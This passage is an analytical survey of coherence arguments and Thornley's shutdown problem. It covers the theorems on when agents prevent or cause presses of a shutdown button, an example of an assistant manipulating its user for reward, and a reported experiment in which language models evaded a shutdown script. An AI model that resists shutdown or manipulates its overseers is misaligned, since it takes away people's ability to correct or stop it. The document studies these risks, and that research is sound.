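Bales rejects the premise that every violation of the axioms makes an agent exploitable, citing Continuity, for which Gustafsson had found only something close to a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday to staying at home, and staying at home to dying, but would not accept any risk of death for the holiday. It holds a ticket that gives it a 99.9999 percent chance of the holiday and otherwise death. It would rather stay at home than keep the ticket, and it would rather have the holiday less a penny than stay at home. By transitivity, it would trade the ticket for the holiday less a penny. It would pay the same penny to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. Bales calls such an agent quasi-exploitable rather than exploitable, because it does not accept a guaranteed loss.

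Bales sees little reason to accept the possible reply that AGI will avoid quasi-exploitation too. An AGI designed to promote well-being might regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay a fixed sum to avoid any chance of it. This would not make it an easy target, because if a stranger promised infinite value in return for £100, the AGI would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether some other use of the money had a better chance of producing infinite value.

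Bales chose Continuity because its failure is the most straightforward, but losing Completeness would damage the argument more. An agent that violates only Continuity still ranks all its options, and theorists can represent it with several utilities in strict order of priority. An agent that violates Completeness has gaps in its preferences, and where there is a gap it may choose either option. In a note, Bales suspects that the exploitability argument for Completeness succeeds for his purposes. He says he wants to model how AGI behaves, while Thornley asks whether it will actually decide by maximizing expected utility. Bales does not defend the suspicion, and Petersen's invulnerability result counts against it.

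Bales suggests that, without a money pump for Continuity, theorists could either keep the axiom as a simplifying assumption or drop it and use a more permissive model. Some existing models assume neither Continuity nor Completeness, though he worries that they rule out too little behavior to be useful. Some theorists want AI systems to violate these axioms. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), for example, treats preferential gaps and violations of Continuity as requirements for safety.

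### Shah's construction

Even if AGI did act as if it maximized expected utility, this fact alone would not help anyone predict its behavior. Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that, for any agent, we can define a utility function that gives one point for whichever action the agent would choose after each possible history of observations and actions, and zero for any other action. The agent earns a point at every step, and no other behavior could earn more.

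For example, suppose a robot twitches twice, each time to the left or the right. It twitches left first, and it always follows a twitch in one direction with a twitch in the other.

| Sequence | Points for first twitch | Points for second twitch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Left, left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot twitches left and then right, which earns the highest total, so it maximizes expected utility. A robot that always twitched right would maximize another utility function built the same way.

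Bales treats an apparent victim of a money pump similarly. An agent pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to trade the carrot for an apple. Perhaps it values a banana most at the first trade, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third. On that description, it has no circular preferences and gets what it wants each time.

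The trick works only if utility can depend on the whole history. If utility depended only on what the agent finally had, and more money was always better, no utility function would fit an agent that ended up with an apple and three pennies less. But Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI system would care only about the state of the world at a single moment. People also care about what happens along the way. In Grace's example, a traveler pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, but the airline hasn't exploited them.

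Shah disputed the inference from expected utility maximization to danger. People worry about AI systems that pursue goals across many situations and accumulate resources along the way, and the twitching robot does neither. He agreed that people were likely to build goal-directed AI, but he argued that the reasons to expect this are empirical facts about people and how they build AI, and that no theorem about preferences can replace them.

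His construction also matters for the shutdown problem. An agent that always obeys its shutdown button maximizes some utility function over histories, so expected utility maximization alone cannot imply resistance to shutdown. This helps a designer little, because she would have to know what obedience requires in every situation before she could write the function down. Soares and colleagues wanted a function that would produce the right behavior without a list of what to do in each situation.

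The model becomes informative once something else determines the utilities. Levine notes that the same behavior fits many combinations of a goal and a model of the world, but that an observer who knows the goal can often infer the agent's model of the world. Suppose an agent wants to cure a patient and must choose between two treatments, one of which can work only if a hidden condition is present and the other only if it is absent. An observer varies the probability of the condition and sees that the agent switches treatments at 25 percent. The agent must consider the two treatments equally good at that point, so it must think the first is three times as likely to work when the condition is present as the second is when it is absent.

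### Grace's force toward goal-directed behavior

In her 2021 reply to Shah, Grace accepts that any behavior is logically compatible with coherence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* contains the same concession. But she argues that forecasters need to know which kinds of behavior coherence makes more likely. She adds that an agent's coherence depends on its internal preferences and beliefs as well as its behavior.

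Her example is two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying sitting in the car. The other cannot agree on where to go, because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The second car is more likely to drive off, once the couple has settled the argument.

An AI system could have a similar internal conflict. Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. An outsider could say that the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it really wants a good membership and low costs, and weighs them inconsistently in different comparisons, it has a reason to change. Its makers may also have reasons to change it, and more coherent programs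 may outcompete it.

Grace guesses that such changes would make an agent more goal-directed because it would stay much as it was, but with fewer conflicts. For example, a company that goes through three chief executives with different plans spends much of its effort undoing its own work. If it stuck to one plan, more of its effort would go toward a single goal. She thinks few agents would resolve their conflicts by becoming devoted to a particular sequence of twitches.

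She does not claim to know how strong this force is. Humans still violate the axioms after hundreds of thousands of years, and coherence arguments may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences inside it.

Shah is right about what follows from the theorem, and Grace is right that forecasters care about probabilities. But her case rests on hypotheses, which she offers as guesses, about what AI systems are like inside and how they would change. It also shows less about preferential gaps than about conflicts. She imagines a creature that is "indifferent" to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, and expects it to settle on a value of twelve. Decision theorists would call this a preferential gap, since changing the price by one ball does not give the creature a preference. It would lose five blue balls if it bought a red ball for fifteen and sold it for ten,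 but a rule like Petersen's prevents this without removing the gap. A fixed price might still serve the creature better on average, as the cutoff policy did for the accountant, but that is a weaker incentive than avoiding an outright loss.

After AI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a critic of Shah's construction argued that reinforcement learning, which trains systems by scoring what they do, would eliminate any preference for going around in circles. A defender of Shah agreed that this is a good reason to expect AI systems to care about outcomes, but replied that it is the extra premise Shah had asked for. The defender was right, and the premise has to come from evidence about training. Levine warns that this evidence is complicated, because agents trained to maximize a reward often don't adopt it as their goal, especially outside the training environment.

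### What a better argument would need

Bales thinks an improved argument would predict only a tendency toward expected utility maximization, and would include substantive claims about what AGI's utilities are likely to be. If AGI descends from current systems, studying them may provide evidence about its utilities. Theorists could also argue that simple utility functions are more likely than complicated ones. An AGI that valued every chess game it won, with no limit on when, where or how often, would have a reason to survive and acquire resources, like Omohundro's chess robot. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which both cite Bales, belong to a separate literature on whether AGI would seek power in this way.

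These additions take away some of the original argument's appeal, which was that it assumed so little. Riley Harris, who summarized the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, where Bales wrote it, asks whether the new assumptions would produce all the predictions by themselves, making the utility framework unnecessary. Bales raises a similar worry. He proposes using several models side by side, including expected utility theory, game theory and informal ideas about goals, and expecting all of them to be unreliable.

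*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that existing large language models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training data. If this is correct, AI systems may be moving toward expected utility maximization whether or not anyone exploits them, and researchers can study the content of their utilities directly. The finding would support the conclusion of the argument Bales criticized, but not its premises. To rule out preferential gaps, researchers would also have to test how a model responds to small improvements in options between which it has no settled preference.

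### Coherence within a context

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use Bales's points about cost and prediction in their broader case against preference-based alignment. To predict what AI systems will do, they recommend studying how training works, which systems would succeed in markets or evolutionary competition, and what systems can do with limited computing power.

They also argue that if nothing forces advanced AI to maximize expected utility, designers can build systems that are coherent only within a particular context, as tools are. Such systems could respect gaps in people's preferences, whereas an assistant with complete preferences might steer its user toward one career before the user has formed a preference. Context-bound systems might also be safer, since researchers have shown that maximizers of many utility functions seek power and avoid shutdown.

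Giving an assistant a separate reward function for each task would not prevent manipulation if the assistant also cared about its total reward. Suppose, with invented figures, that it expects a reward of 4 from the hard task its user wants and 10 from an easy one, and that talking the user into the easy task reduces that reward by 1. It then expects 9 from manipulating the user and only 4 from serving them honestly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe shutdown as a special case, in which the assistant moves to a context that never brings any reward. Following Thornley, they propose that the assistant's preferences be complete within each context but not across contexts, so that it does not prefer one task to another.

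Bales's weaker claim creates a difficulty for this proposal. A general assistant constantly changes tasks, so it would keep encountering the gaps between contexts. Bales expects the pressure toward coherence to be strongest in such familiar situations, at least where a gap could leave the assistant worse off.

### AI with absolute constraints

In *Absolutist AI* (2023), the philosopher Mitchell Barrington proposes training AI systems never to perform certain acts, such as killing, however much good the acts would do. An absolutist AI might prefer that nobody press its shutdown button, but it would have duties not to interfere and to comply. Its designers would not have to balance the utility of shutting down against that of continuing, as Soares and colleagues tried to do.

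In Barrington's model, the agent compares options first by how seriously it expects them to violate its duties, and uses expected value only to break ties. Without rounding, this rule would forbid driving to the supermarket, since every drive carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. Barrington therefore has the agent round the expected violation. If one killing counts as −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest tenth, a 1 percent risk of killing one person counts as 0, and the agent may accept it for a good enough reason, while a 1 percent risk of killing a thousand people counts as −10.

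Rounding makes the agent violate Independence. Barrington imagines Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber and knows that one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the chamber about to fire is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If the chamber is empty, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and not pulling it will have no effect. Ronnie should not pull the trigger if he knows the chamber is loaded, because he would certainly kill Amber, or if he knows it is empty, because he would frighten her for nothing. But if he doesn't know, the 1 percent risk of killing her rounds to zero and he should pull it.

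This seems to make Ronnie vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose someone will tell him which chamber is loaded unless he pays a dollar. He knows that he won't pull the trigger once he is told, whatever he learns, so he pays to stay ignorant and then pulls it. He could have saved the dollar by listening and pulling the trigger anyway, but if the chamber were loaded, he would have knowingly killed Amber. Barrington's general reply to money pumps, which also covers this case, is that an absolutist does not judge acts by their outcomes alone, so an agent that gives up a better outcome to keep its duties has not failed by its own standards.

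Barrington also argues that training would not gradually remove the constraints. Developers could penalize the risks an agent takes as well as bad results. For example, they would penalize an agent for prescribing a painkiller with a 50 percent chance of killing the patient, even if the patient recovered. An agent trained this way loses no reward by keeping its duties, so it has no incentive to drop them. Alternatively, developers could combine a system that maximizes value with a second that vetoes unacceptable risks. The first would learn that it gains nothing by proposing forbidden acts.

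Both designs address pressure from training, but not the possibility that less scrupulous systems would outcompete absolutist ones. Barrington also concedes that a system will look for loopholes in its duties, so developers must specify those duties precisely. The agent penalized for risk still maximizes expected utility in Shah's broad sense, because it maximizes expected reward, and its reward depends on the risks it took as well as on the results. Barrington's argument is more convincing as a claim about what such an agent maximizes. Pressure to avoid losing reward would not teach it to care only about results if its reward never depended on results alone.

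## Shutdownability and the first theorem

Barrington proposes giving an AI system a duty not to interfere with its shutdown button. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley asks what would make an agent interfere. He proves three theorems showing that agents behave in troublesome ways if their preferences and reasoning meet certain conditions. To be sure that an agent will leave its button alone, its designers must therefore be sure that it violates at least one of these conditions. The first theorem relates an agent's preferences to its behavior toward the button.

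### Three requirements

Thornley calls an agent shutdownable if it shuts down when people want it to. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero is shutdownable because it presumably doesn't know that people could switch it off, and it has no way to stop them. Its goals therefore don't affect whether it shuts down. They would if it knew about its off switch and could disable the switch, threaten its overseers or copy itself to another server.

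An agent that always did what people wanted would also be shutdownable. Thornley does not rely on this, because nobody yet knows how to train such an agent. Even if someone did, the agent might keep pursuing what people wanted during its training after they had changed their minds.

He assumes instead that the overseers have a button that sends a shutdown signal. If the button always works and stays under their control, and the agent always obeys the signal, the agent is shutdownable. The shutdown problem is to design a powerful agent that

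1. shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button,
2. does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues goals competently.

Competence is on the list because developers who could build only feeble shutdownable agents might choose to build useful ones that are not shutdownable.

The ban on causing a press is open to dispute. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent that wanted someone to press its button might do harm in order to alarm its overseers. In *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson nevertheless propose building AI systems that seek their own shutdown, and argue that the proposal can overcome this problem. Thorstad leaves the ban out of his version in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He sees nothing obviously wrong with an agent encouraging people to shut it down if its actions would lead to a catastrophe.

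### Shutdownability and corrigibility

Thornley's requirements are narrower than the notion of corrigibility that Soares and colleagues introduced. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least tell the programmers about them. It also preserves their ability to correct the system as it modifies itself or creates new agents. An agent that refused every change to its goals would not be corrigible, but it could still meet all three of Thornley's requirements.

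Soares and colleagues examined a technique, adapted from Stuart Armstrong, that compensates an agent for shutting down. If someone presses the shutdown button, a correction to the agent's utility gives it exactly the expected utility it would have had if the button had not been pressed. Such an agent shuts down on command, and it won't give up any task utility merely to change the chance of a press. But because the correction offsets whatever utility it loses after a press, an agent writing the control software for machinery on a building site won't accept even a slight delay to make the machinery stop on command, so it would shut itself down and leave the machines running.

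The technique also fails by Thornley's narrower standard. In another of their examples, an agent gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the agent would expect 10 in the unpressed case. The correction would give it 10 in the pressed case too. The agent therefore builds the arm and causes its own shutdown half the time.

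*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method that is meant to satisfy four of the five requirements that Soares and colleagues placed on a utility function, and an extension for the remaining one, which concerns new agents. The paper also lists requirements from Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, such as keeping people informed enough to know when to request shutdown, and ensuring that shutdown does no harm. Thornley's problem includes neither of these, so an agent that shut down halfway through a surgical operation could still meet his three requirements.

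### The formal setting

Thornley's model divides time into steps. At each step the environment is in some state, and the agent chooses an action, either predictably or at random. The state and the action determine how likely each state is at the next step. A state here is the condition of the environment at a moment, unlike the farmer's wet and dry years, which were different ways the world might be. A complete sequence of states and actions is a trajectory.

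This setup is close to a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, but it has no reward function because Thornley is describing an agent that has finished training. The agent has beliefs about how likely each trajectory is to follow each action, so each action gives it a lottery over trajectories. It weakly prefers one action to another exactly when it weakly prefers the first action's lottery to the second's. Thornley also assumes that an agent never chooses an action if it strictly prefers another available one. He assumes nothing about which action it chooses when it has no preference.

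The theorem concerns what he calls a shutdown-influencing state. Imagine a warehouse robot whose overseer is walking toward its shutdown button and may press it. The robot can do one of three things:

- Leave: do nothing about the button. The robot thinks the overseer will press it with probability g.
- Prevent: block the door, say. This lowers the probability of a press to f.
- Cause: knock over a shelf to alarm the overseer, say. This raises the probability to h.

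So f < g < h. Only two states can follow. Either the overseer has pressed the button and the robot shuts down immediately, or the button is unpressed and the robot carries on. The robot's choice changes how likely each state is, but not what is likely to happen once the robot is in it. Blocking the door must therefore use no battery power and have no effect on the robot's later work. Real interference would rarely be this free of side effects, and Thornley drops this assumption in his third theorem.

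A reader of the forum version objected that people don't want agents to hold their probability of shutdown constant in every situation. Thornley agreed, and replied that he wants an agent to have no preference among its actions only in shutdown-influencing states, where it can influence nothing but shutdown.

### The six conditions

The theorem applies to any agent that satisfies six conditions.

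- Option Set Independence: whether the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action it could take now, and uses these predictions to work out which lottery each action gives.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in what it did in shutdown-influencing states.
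- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, it does not mind if probability moves from one to the other inside a larger lottery.
- Transitivity: the same condition as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower chance of X, with Y otherwise.

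Backward Induction requires only one step of foresight. It also lets the agent care about its past, because the lotteries are over whole trajectories, including everything the agent has already done. Likewise, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation lets the robot care a great deal about whether the overseer presses the button. It requires only that, if the rest of the trajectory is the same, the robot does not care whether it blocked the door.

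The condition with the longest name requires, for example, that an agent indifferent between X and Y also be indifferent between a lottery with a 10 percent chance of X, 40 percent of Y and 50 percent of Z, and one with a 30 percent chance of X, 20 percent of Y and 50 percent of Z.

### The theorem and its proof

In a shutdown-influencing state, an agent that satisfies all six conditions reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed. Thornley calls such an agent shutdown-averse. If it has the opposite preference, it reliably chooses Cause, and he calls it shutdown-seeking.

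For a simple check, suppose the robot maximizes expected utility, with f = 0.1, g = 0.5 and h = 0.9. If it values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 0, Prevent has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

| Action | Probability of a press | Carrying on 10, shutdown 0 | Carrying on 0, shutdown 10 | Both 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
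| Cause | 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Leave is never the best action unless the two outcomes are equally good. Even a small difference between them is enough to rule it out. If carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 9.99, the three actions are worth 9.999, 9.995 and 9.991, and the robot still always chooses Prevent.

Thornley proves the same result without using utilities. U(Leave) is the lottery the robot expects if it chooses Leave and the button stays unpressed. P(Leave) is the lottery it expects if it chooses Leave and the overseer presses the button. The same notation applies to the other actions. Suppose the robot prefers U(Prevent) to P(Prevent).

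1. U(Prevent), U(Leave) and U(Cause) differ only in what the robot did before it knew whether the overseer would press the button. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation makes the robot indifferent between the matching trajectories, and Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries extends this to the lotteries themselves. The same reasoning applies to P(Prevent), P(Leave) and P(Cause).
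2. Transitivity carries a preference across ties, so the robot also prefers U(Leave) to P(Leave).
3. By Better Chances, it prefers a 90 percent chance of U(Leave), with P(Leave) otherwise, to an even chance of each. The even chance is exactly what choosing Leave would give it.
4. The 90 percent gamble is not yet what Prevent gives, because its trajectories record that the robot chose Leave. But the robot is indifferent between this gamble and one with the same probabilities over U(Prevent) and P(Prevent). By Transitivity, it prefers that second gamble to the even chance.
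5. Similar reasoning shows that it prefers the second gamble to what Cause gives. Backward Induction tells the robot that Prevent is the action that gives this gamble, so it never chooses Leave or Cause.

The proof for a robot that prefers shutdown is symmetric. Both proofs rely on Option Set Independence throughout. The 90 percent gamble over U(Leave) and P(Leave) isn't available to the robot, and an agent whose preferences depended on which options were available might rank that gamble differently against the options it actually has.

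### Which agents the theorem covers

The proof doesn't assume completeness, so an agent may have any number of preferential gaps and still choose Prevent. Suppose a robot prefers one option to another only if two utility functions both favor it. The first function assigns 10 to carrying on and 0 to shutting down, and the second assigns 6 and 2. The expected values under the two functions are 9 and 5.6 for Prevent, 5 and 4 for Leave, and 1 and 2.4 for Cause. Both functions favor Prevent, so the robot prefers it, whatever gaps it has elsewhere. To escape the theorem, the robot needs a gap between carrying on and shutting down. If the second function instead assigns 2 to carrying on and 6 to shutting down, it ranks the actions in the opposite order from the first, and the robot has no preference among them.

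The conditions also omit Independence and Continuity, but they remain close to expected utility theory. One of them, Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, works like Independence for cases where the agent is indifferent. An agent that satisfied the conditions and also had complete and continuous preferences would be an expected utility maximizer. The theorem therefore extends beyond expected utility maximizers mainly to agents with preferential gaps and agents that give some outcomes absolute priority over others.

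The theorem depends on Better Chances being stated with strict preference. Thorstad restates it with weak preference, so that a higher chance of a better lottery need only be at least as good as a lower one, and the theorem doesn't follow from that version. An agent that judged every lottery by its worst possible outcome would satisfy the weak version, but would be indifferent between Prevent, Leave and Cause as long as each carried some risk of the outcome it liked less.

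Soares and colleagues considered only expected utility maximizers, in a model with one action, an observation of the button and a final action. Their theorems concern manipulation that requires the agent to give up some utility. In the earlier example, the agent gave up 1 of its 10 units of task utility to interfere. It gains by deceiving the overseers if the reward for shutdown is below 7.75, and by alarming them if the reward is above 10.25. Between those values, it leaves the button alone. This safe range narrows as the agent has to give up less, and if it gives up nothing, the only safe reward is exactly 10. In Thornley's shutdown-influencing state, the agent gives up nothing by manipulating, so the slightest preference is enough to make his agents interfere.

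His result covers a more general class of agents, and it establishes when an incentive to interfere will lead to interference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalizes Soares and colleagues in a different direction. It still assumes that the agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, but allows many steps and an environment that the agent can only partly observe. The agent can switch itself off and earn nothing from then on, or tamper with its rewards so that each later one is more than twice the ordinary maximum. The paper shows that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across all such environments.

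### What agents would prefer

The theorem covers what follows if an agent prefers its button pressed or prefers it unpressed, not whether any agent will have such a preference. If an agent has none, Better Chances implies that it also has no preference among Prevent, Leave and Cause. It may still pick Prevent some of the time, so this doesn't quite guarantee safety. Whether it would do so in practice depends on how it regards the downsides of interfering, which the setting leaves out.

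The usual reason to expect an agent to prefer staying on is that it cannot achieve its goal once it is shut down, as Omohundro's chess robot illustrated. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom Thornley quotes, makes the same point by noting that a dead agent cannot fetch coffee. Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals. Survival helps it fetch coffee, but may not serve all its goals taken together if one of them is to respect what people want.

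Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar offered a more formal argument in 2023. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have led to the best behavior in training. They then considered an unfamiliar situation where the agent can shut down or move to states that it can keep returning to. If a reward function favors shutdown, swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward for one of those states gives a new function, under which a patient enough agent does better by not shutting down. Each additional state allows another swap, so when there are many such states, only a small minority of functions favor shutdown.

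The weak point is the assumption of equal likelihood. Thorstad compares it to supposing that a system trained not to steal garden snakes might just as easily steal an albino snake as leave it alone, because it had never seen one. Systems that learn what theft is are less likely to make that mistake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* raises a related objection to earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which also swapped an agent's values around. The results of most such swaps reveal little about how a particular agent will behave.

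Experiments provide some direct evidence. In one that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of math problems, then warned them that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown and answered further problems 88 to 95 percent of the time. When a prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

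The models acted much as the theorem predicts for agents that would rather finish a task than stop halfway. But in two of the three models, a single instruction overrode whatever preference they had, and the experiment involved only one kind of low-stakes task. Thornley's argument that such preferences will be common relies on his second theorem rather than on tests of this kind. In that theorem, he derives the preferences from the fine distinctions that an agent must make to be useful.

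## The second and third theorems, on discrimination and patience

The first theorem shows a motive to interfere with the shutdown button only in agents that prefer carrying on to shutting down, or the reverse. Designers might therefore hope to build an agent that never has either preference. Thornley's second theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences will rarely lack both if it makes the distinctions its work requires. His third theorem concerns the hope that an agent will lose more by interfering than it gains.

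### Why ties are fragile

The second theorem covers agents that satisfy Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Suppose such an agent lacks a preference between two lotteries, X and Y. Then:

- if it prefers some lottery to X, it also prefers that lottery to Y;
- if it prefers some lottery to Y, it also prefers that lottery to X;
- if it prefers X to some lottery, it also prefers Y to that lottery;
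- if it prefers Y to some lottery, it also prefers X to that lottery.

The proof starts from completeness, which rules out a preferential gap between X and Y, so the agent must be indifferent between them. Transitivity then implies that if the agent prefers something to X, it also prefers it to Y. The other three cases follow in the same way.

Option Set Independence matters because the proof combines preferences between lotteries that the agent may never have to choose among at once. An agent might always consider shutdown exactly as good as its best alternative. It would then be indifferent between shutdown and finding four facts if those were its only options, and between shutdown and finding five facts if it could find five. The theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because how it ranks shutdown depends on which options it has.

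### The fact-finding agent

Thornley illustrates the theorem with an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its trajectory may be short or long, and it may discover from zero to five facts in either. Between trajectories of the same length, it always prefers the one with more facts.

There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. If the agent lacks a preference between finding three facts in a short trajectory and finding three in a long one, then by the theorem it prefers a long trajectory with four or five facts to the short one with three, and prefers the short one to a long trajectory with two facts or fewer. So for each short trajectory, there is at most one long trajectory where the agent lacks a preference between the two. The agent therefore lacks a preference in at most 6 pairs and has one in at least 30.

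An agent that cares only about the number of facts it finds has no preference in exactly six of the 36 pairs. It prefers the long trajectory in 15 pairs and the short trajectory in the other 15. An agent that always prefers to run longer, however few facts it finds, prefers the long trajectory in all 36.

Thornley admits that the example is too precise, since a useful agent only needs to generally prefer more facts. Agents with coarser preferences can have more ties, as some invented variations of the example show.

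| What the agent distinguishes within each length | Most pairs without a preference | Fewest pairs with a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Every number of facts | 6 | 30 |
| Every number except four from five | 8 | 28 |
| Only no facts from some facts | 26 | 10 |
| Nothing | 36 | 0 |

An agent that has no preference between finding four facts and finding five might still be useful. An agent that has no preference between one fact and five is much less useful, and an agent that makes no distinctions is useless. But the more finely an agent ranks its results, the fewer ties it can have between running for a short time and running for a long time, so there is a trade-off between discrimination and shutdownability. For example, if the agent could find anything from 0 to 99 facts in either a short or a long run and ranked every number, at most 100 of the 10,000 pairs of short-run and long-run results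 could be ties.

### From doing a job well to caring about the button

In the essay on incomplete preferences, Thornley reduces the argument to three trajectories. A money-making agent prefers a long trajectory in which it makes $2 to a long trajectory in which it makes $1. If it is indifferent between any given short trajectory and the $1 long trajectory, it prefers the $2 long trajectory to the short one. If it is instead indifferent between the short trajectory and the $2 long trajectory, it prefers the short one to the $1 long trajectory. Either way, it has a preference between the short trajectory and one of the long ones. Thornley notes that John Wentworth had made a similar point.

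An agent with no preferences among trajectories of the same length would choose among them at random, so it could not reliably make money or find facts. Designers therefore have to give an agent preferences about what it achieves in a given time. If the agent also satisfies Completeness and Transitivity, those preferences imply others about how long it runs, even if nobody trained it to value survival.

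The first theorem implies that such preferences lead the agent to try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button. Thornley notes that an agent that tried to get the button pressed would still be shutdownable but less useful, particularly if it provoked its overseers by misbehaving.

But an agent may encounter some pairs far more often than others, so the figure of 30 pairs out of 36 doesn't estimate how often it will want to interfere. Suppose an agent that cares only about facts has already found every fact within its reach. It expects to have the same number of facts whether or not someone presses the button, so it always faces one of the six ties. Inferring that an agent will often interfere because it has many preferences assumes that agents usually have something left to gain or lose when people consider shutting them down. That is plausible for an agent in the middle of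 a job, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

### Trajectories as lists of utilities

The first theorem assumes that interference uses no resources. In practice, an agent that spends a minute blocking a door can't use that minute to look for facts. Thornley calls such considerations "resource-preserving reasons" for leaving the button alone, and uses the third theorem to argue that designers can't rely on them.

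He assumes that a number can measure how well the agent achieves its goals at each time step. He calls these numbers utilities, but unlike the utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, they do not by themselves determine which trajectory the agent prefers. For the fact-finding agent, the utility at each step could be the number of facts it finds. The list ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ describes a trajectory in which the agent finds six facts at the first step and two at the second, and shuts down at the third because someone has pressed the button.

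These lists can stand in for trajectories if the agent satisfies Pareto Indifference. This condition requires the agent to be indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same utility at every step and the button is either pressed at the same step in both or never pressed in either. Such an agent doesn't care whether it blocked a door along the way, unless doing so affected its utilities or the timing of the press.

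A perfectly patient agent does not care in what order its utilities come. It is indifferent between ⟨1, 0, 3, 4, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 3, 4, 1, shutdown⟩, for example. The theorem requires much less. Let *i* and *j* be the utilities at an earlier and a later step, and let **a**, **b** and **c** be the stretches of the list before, between and after them, any of which may be empty. Minimal Patience compares three trajectories, where *e* is a positive number:

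- Original: ⟨**a**, *i*, **b**, *j*, **c**⟩
- Wait: ⟨**a**, *i* − *e*, **b**, *j* + *ke*, **c**⟩
- Rush: ⟨**a**, *i* + *e*, **b**, *j* − *le*, **c**⟩

The condition requires that, for at least one choice of all these values, the agent prefers Wait to Original and Original to Rush.

In other words, in at least one case the agent would give up *e* now to gain *ke* later, and would turn down an extra *e* now if it meant losing *le* later. Thornley calls these two preferences Patience when the values are left open, so an agent may satisfy Patience for some sets of values and not others.

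Suppose an agent multiplies utility at the second step by 0.8 and adds it to utility at the first. ⟨10, 10⟩ is then worth 18. The agent prefers ⟨6, 16⟩, worth 18.8, to ⟨10, 10⟩, but does not prefer ⟨14, 4⟩, worth 17.2, to ⟨10, 10⟩. It therefore satisfies Patience for these values, with *e* equal to 4 and both *k* and *l* equal to 1.5.

An agent without even minimal patience would try to get as much as possible at the next step and ignore everything after it. A step lasts only until the agent's next action, so Thornley expects such an agent to seem to us to be flailing about. He argues that a useful agent must satisfy Patience for many sets of values.

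### The three cases of the proof

The discounting agent's trade-offs between the two steps don't determine its preferences about shutdown. In ⟨10, shutdown⟩, someone presses the button at the second step. Completeness implies that the agent prefers ⟨10, 10⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩, prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨10, 10⟩, or is indifferent between them.

1. The agent prefers to carry on. It prefers ⟨6, 16⟩ to ⟨10, 10⟩ and ⟨10, 10⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩, so by Transitivity it prefers ⟨6, 16⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩. It would give up 4 units at the first step to carry on and get 16 at the second.
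2. The agent prefers to shut down. It prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨10, 10⟩ and ⟨10, 10⟩ to ⟨14, 4⟩, so it prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨14, 4⟩. It would give up 4 units at the first step to shut down instead of carrying on with only 4.
3. The agent is indifferent. It prefers ⟨6, 16⟩ to ⟨10, 10⟩ and is indifferent between ⟨10, 10⟩ and ⟨10, shutdown⟩, so it prefers ⟨6, 16⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩. By the same reasoning, it prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨14, 4⟩. It would make either sacrifice.

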